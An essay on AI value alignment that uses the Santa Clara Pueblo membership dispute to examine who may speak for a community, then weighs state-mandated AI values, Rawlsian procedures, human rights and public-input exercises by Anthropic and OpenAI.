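Santa Clara Pueblo is a Native American people in New Mexico, more than 600 years old, with about 1,350 members in the 1970s. In 1939 its governing Council passed an ordinance on membership. Men who married outside the Pueblo could pass membership on to their children, women who did so could not, and no outsider could ever join. Custom covered children born outside marriage, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975) and Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), the current membership law. Together, the ordinance and the customs worked like this:

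| Parents | Child |
|---|---|
| Two members, married | Member |
| Father a member, married to a non-member | Member |
| Mother a member, married to a non-member | Not a member |
| Mother a member, unmarried | Member |
| Father a member, not married to the non-member mother | Not a member |

Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941 and brought up their children on the Pueblo's land. Their daughter Audrey spoke Tewa, the traditional language, and took part in religious ceremonies. But she couldn't vote in the Pueblo's elections or inherit her mother's home, and she had no right to stay there after her mother died. If her parents had never married, she would have been a member.

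Martinez first asked the Pueblo to recognise her daughter Audrey in 1946, and from 1963 she asked repeatedly. When her representative refused to raise the matter in the Council, she got permission to address it herself. She formed a committee with other women in her position, persuaded the authorities to call a meeting of the whole Pueblo, and tried to have her husband naturalised. When none of this worked, she and Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws.

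At the trial, both sides claimed to be defending Santa Clara culture. The Pueblo argued that the ordinance wrote down an ancient custom. Martinez's side answered that a parent's sex has little to do with whether a child grows up Santa Claran. They noted that the ordinance excluded Audrey but admitted some men's children who had grown up far away and couldn't speak the language.

The judge found that tradition partly supported both the rule's defenders and its critics. The Council adopted the rule because mixed marriages had suddenly increased and were straining the Pueblo's resources. Before 1939 such marriages were rare and the Council considered each family separately, so any fixed rule broke with the past. But Santa Clarans had also generally expected name, kinship and residence to follow the father. Both practices were traditional, and the Council chose which to turn into law. This is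 close to what Narayan calls selective labelling.

The judge ruled for the Pueblo because he thought its people should decide which of their values would help their culture survive. In 1976 an appeals court reversed his decision. It held that a rule that treats the sexes differently needs a very strong justification, and that the Pueblo's rule lacked one because it was recent and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

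The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision again in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the ordinance was discriminatory. Tribes, like other sovereign governments, are immune from lawsuits unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and here it hadn't. The Pueblo's governor had no such immunity, but the justices concluded that the Act didn't imply a right to sue him. The only remedy Congress had written into the Act was habeas corpus, which allows people to challenge their detention, and Congress had considered and rejected wider federal review. Anyone with a different complaint would have to take it to the tribe's own institutions.

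Justice White dissented. He pointed out that the Santa Clara Council both made the laws and judged complaints about them, so Martinez would have to take her complaint to the body whose rule she was challenging.

The Pueblo's members eventually voted overwhelmingly to change the rule, as *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reported, and the Council repealed the ordinance in December 2014. A child born since then to one member, mother or father, may join if a majority of the Council approves. People born earlier to one member parent have to apply, and must state on the form how well they speak Tewa, how far they have taken part in the Pueblo's traditional activities, and whether they have ever disobeyed the Council. These criteria are much closer to Martinez's case for upbringing and to Patten's account of culture. But the Council doesn't have to give reasons for refusing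 these older applicants, and no court can review its decision.

### Self-government and its critics

The trial judge wrote that to overturn a tribe's decision about membership, however good the reason, is "to destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". Santa Clarans, unlike a federal judge, have to live with the rule. The argument has particular force for a people who had endured three centuries of Spanish, and later American, domination. Skenandore (2002), in *Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, also argues that a tribe's right to define its membership outweighs the claim to equal rights. Skenandore is Oneida, and her position shows that Native women don't all side with Martinez.

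The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that defenders of group rights paid too little attention to who runs the group. Her *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* summarises her view that a minority's self-proclaimed leaders, who are almost always men, shouldn't be its only spokesmen. She wanted younger women included when a state negotiates group rights, since older women may have come to accept the group's rules and help enforce them. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this sounds a little like "divide and rule". He has a point, because an outsider who decides which women are too compromised to be heard is choosing the group's spokespeople for it.

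Reitman (2005), in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, pairs Okin's question with one from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who asks whether feminism is bad for multiculturalism. Kukathas thinks individuals are free to associate and live by rules that others dislike, and that the state should mostly not interfere as long as they can leave. He doesn't think groups have special rights. But a right to leave didn't help Audrey Martinez, who wanted to be let in. For her mother, leaving would have meant giving up her home and her neighbours to protest against a rule about her children.

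Kymlicka distinguishes a group's protection from the larger society, such as secure land rights, from its power to restrict its own members. He supports the first and objects to the second. But he also doubts that outsiders may force liberal principles on a self-governing people, just as one country usually may not force them on another. Protection and restriction can be hard to separate. The ordinance restricted women who married outside the Pueblo, but it also kept the Pueblo's limited land from passing to outsiders.

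In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Ayelet Shachar proposes dividing authority between the group and the state. For example, a religious community might decide who is validly married, while the state decides how a divorcing couple shares its property. If one authority treats a member badly, she can turn to the other, which gives both a reason to treat her well. At Santa Clara, such a division might have left the Council in charge of voting and office while securing Audrey's right to stay in her home. But somebody outside the Pueblo would have had to enforce that right, and defenders of tribal sovereignty object to such outside enforcement.

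Later events support both sides. The Pueblo's members ended the rule without a court order, which is how defenders of self-government think reform should happen. But it took 75 years. Audrey was a baby when her mother first applied for her, and in her late sixties when the Council repealed the ordinance.

### Asking a community about itself

If a developer had asked "the Pueblo" in 1975 whether Audrey was a Santa Claran, the Council would have said no and Martinez's committee would have said yes. The Council had the legal authority to decide who was a member, but not what Santa Clarans thought of the rule, which was a question of fact. A chatbot can therefore report a council's rule as the law without presenting it as everyone's belief. It should also say when the rule applied, because a model trained on decades of writing about this case might describe the repealed ordinance as current.

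Respect for self-government gives outsiders a reason not to overrule the Council, but it doesn't justify a company taking the Council's side when a member of the Pueblo asks for advice.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, questions whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values, since technical skill doesn't make anyone competent to interpret another culture. She would give this authority, which she calls "interpretive sovereignty", to the communities affected. She also acknowledges that anthropology, whose concepts she recommends, did much of its early work for colonial administrators and imposed categories on people who hadn't chosen them. Her proposal would bring the decision closer to the people it affects, but at Santa Clara those people disagreed, so a developer who gave them the question would still have to choose between the Council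 and the committee, or listen to both.

### When a state names the nation's values

Governments claim to speak for far larger groups. China's internet regulator declared in 2023 that AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values" and must not subvert state power or undermine national unity. Gardels quotes the declaration in his *Noema* essay *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*. The United States makes a milder claim. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House called for leading open models, which anyone can download, to be "founded on American values".

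Gardels traces Silicon Valley's idea of the sovereign individual to the Judeo-Christian West, and China's idea of the person as part of a collective to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee told him that different cultural zones will censor different things, and Gardels expects each "great cultural space" to set its own limits on what models may write.

Gardels admits that his contrast risks "reductive essentialism", and he gives some space to differences within the West. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, insists that French and American values differ. Gardels doesn't similarly discuss disagreement within China, where his evidence is a set of old traditions and a regulator's order. These don't fit together well. The socialism in the order came to China from Europe, so the order can't simply restate Confucian tradition.

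Defenders of state control still have a reasonable case. Tao and colleagues found on the cultural map that models tend by default to reflect the values of rich Western countries. People elsewhere didn't choose the companies that build these models and can't vote them out. An elected government has a mandate that no company has, and it may be the only body in the country strong enough to make a foreign company change its product. Governments already set limits on broadcasting, advertising and schools.

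An elected government has a mandate to make laws, but that doesn't entitle it to say what its people believe. Voters who elect a party for its tax policy haven't told it what they think about marriage. The phrase "American values" covers both the four in five Americans who wanted to make their parents proud and the one in five who didn't. Some governments weren't elected at all. Gabriel argues that ruling a territory can't by itself give anyone the right to determine how people there use AI, unless we accept a naive form of relativism.

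The Chinese rule also shows how a state can create the appearance of the agreement it claims to represent. Citizens who reject the official values can't use a chatbot that follows the rule to argue against them. Other citizens will then see fewer objections and may conclude that hardly anyone objects, much as Saudi men underestimated support for women working. Asian governments that appealed to "Asian values" in the 1990s also had critics at home, and some of these governments jailed their critics.

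A developer can obey a country's laws without accepting its government as the authority on what its people think. If a law prevents the chatbot from discussing a subject, the chatbot can say it can't help, but it shouldn't tell the woman that everyone in her country agrees with the official view.

### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles for AI among people who will go on disagreeing about morality. He doesn't think the central task is to discover the true morality and build it into machines, because even someone who had found it couldn't prove it to everyone else and would end up imposing it on them. People who disagree may still accept the same principle for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious person might oppose forced marriage because they believe each soul answers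 to God, and an atheist might oppose it because it makes people miserable.

One procedure Gabriel considers is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people would choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects they would want safe AI and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to keep control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst off.

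In the chatbot case, you don't know behind the veil whether you are the daughter or the father, or whether you agree with most of your neighbours. You would probably reject a rule that the chatbot always backs the majority, since you might be in the minority. You might also reject a rule that it always backs daughters against their parents, since you might be a parent with good reason to worry about a suitor. The shared rule, that the chatbot explains both views and says where to get help, would be easier to accept whoever you turned out to be.

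This thought experiment is a useful test, but it isn't neutral. It assumes that people are free and equal, and someone who believes that daughters owe their fathers obedience may reject that assumption. Also, nobody actually agrees to anything. Whoever carries out the experiment decides what everyone else would have chosen, and so speaks for them without asking them.

### Human rights as a limit

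Human rights have the advantage that governments have already agreed to them, at least formally. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and a colleague (2022) propose them as a basis for the values of AI systems. They argue that respect for human rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, so rights would set a minimum. The United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, requires the free and full consent of both people who marry, which would rule out an AI helping parents to force a husband on their daughter.

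Critics object that human rights are Western and that applying them everywhere is a new form of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that the drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that later treaties drew on a wider group of countries after decolonisation. They grant that Western governments have used human rights strategically. But people have also used them against authoritarian rulers and colonial powers, and indigenous movements have claimed them as their own.

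The reply leaves some doubt about 1948, when most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. But people may use an idea regardless of where it came from. The charge is also less convincing from a government accused of abuse than from the people who live under it. If the woman appeals to the Declaration to refuse a husband, she is speaking for herself rather than for the West, and her relatives can't answer her by pointing out where some of the drafters were born.

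Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights not to be harmed, but these rights give little guidance about what an AI should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A minimum set of rights would protect a woman from a forced marriage, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to please her parents by marrying a man she rather likes.

Rights can also conflict. The two main human rights treaties of 1966 guarantee equality between women and men, and their first article gives all peoples the right to determine their own political status. Julia Martinez could have appealed to the guarantee of equality, and the Council to the right to self-determination.

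### Asking the public

Gabriel also considers settling an AI's highest-level principles by voting, discussion and civic engagement. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the country, used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

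The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and kept those with wide support across the two opinion groups that Polis found. They turned these into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the list that Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's list, and was about as capable.

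The exercise mostly left out statements that divided the two groups, such as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. That is sensible if the aim is a set of rules that nearly everyone accepts. But the woman's question is about liberty and the wishes of others, so the resulting constitution would offer her little guidance on it.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a later exercise, *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to requests on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, its staff drafted changes to the document. The company adopted some and put off or declined others. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one influenced the rules for products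 already in use.

Participants in both exercises voted or ranked replies on their own and didn't argue with one another. Discussion might have made a difference. A father who hears a woman describe how her family pressured her may change his mind or explain why he won't, and a developer would learn something from him that a ranking can't record. But confident speakers can dominate a discussion, and a daughter may not speak freely in front of people who know her father. Organisers can reduce these risks by meeting some participants separately and letting everyone vote in private.

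A thousand people also can't authorise a chatbot on behalf of everyone who will use it. All of Anthropic's participants were American adults, so if the woman lives outside the United States, nobody from her country took part. In both exercises the company chose the questions, recruited the participants and decided what to do with their advice, which it could have ignored. Santa Clara's members, by contrast, voted in 2012 on a rule of their own government, and the Council repealed it two years later.
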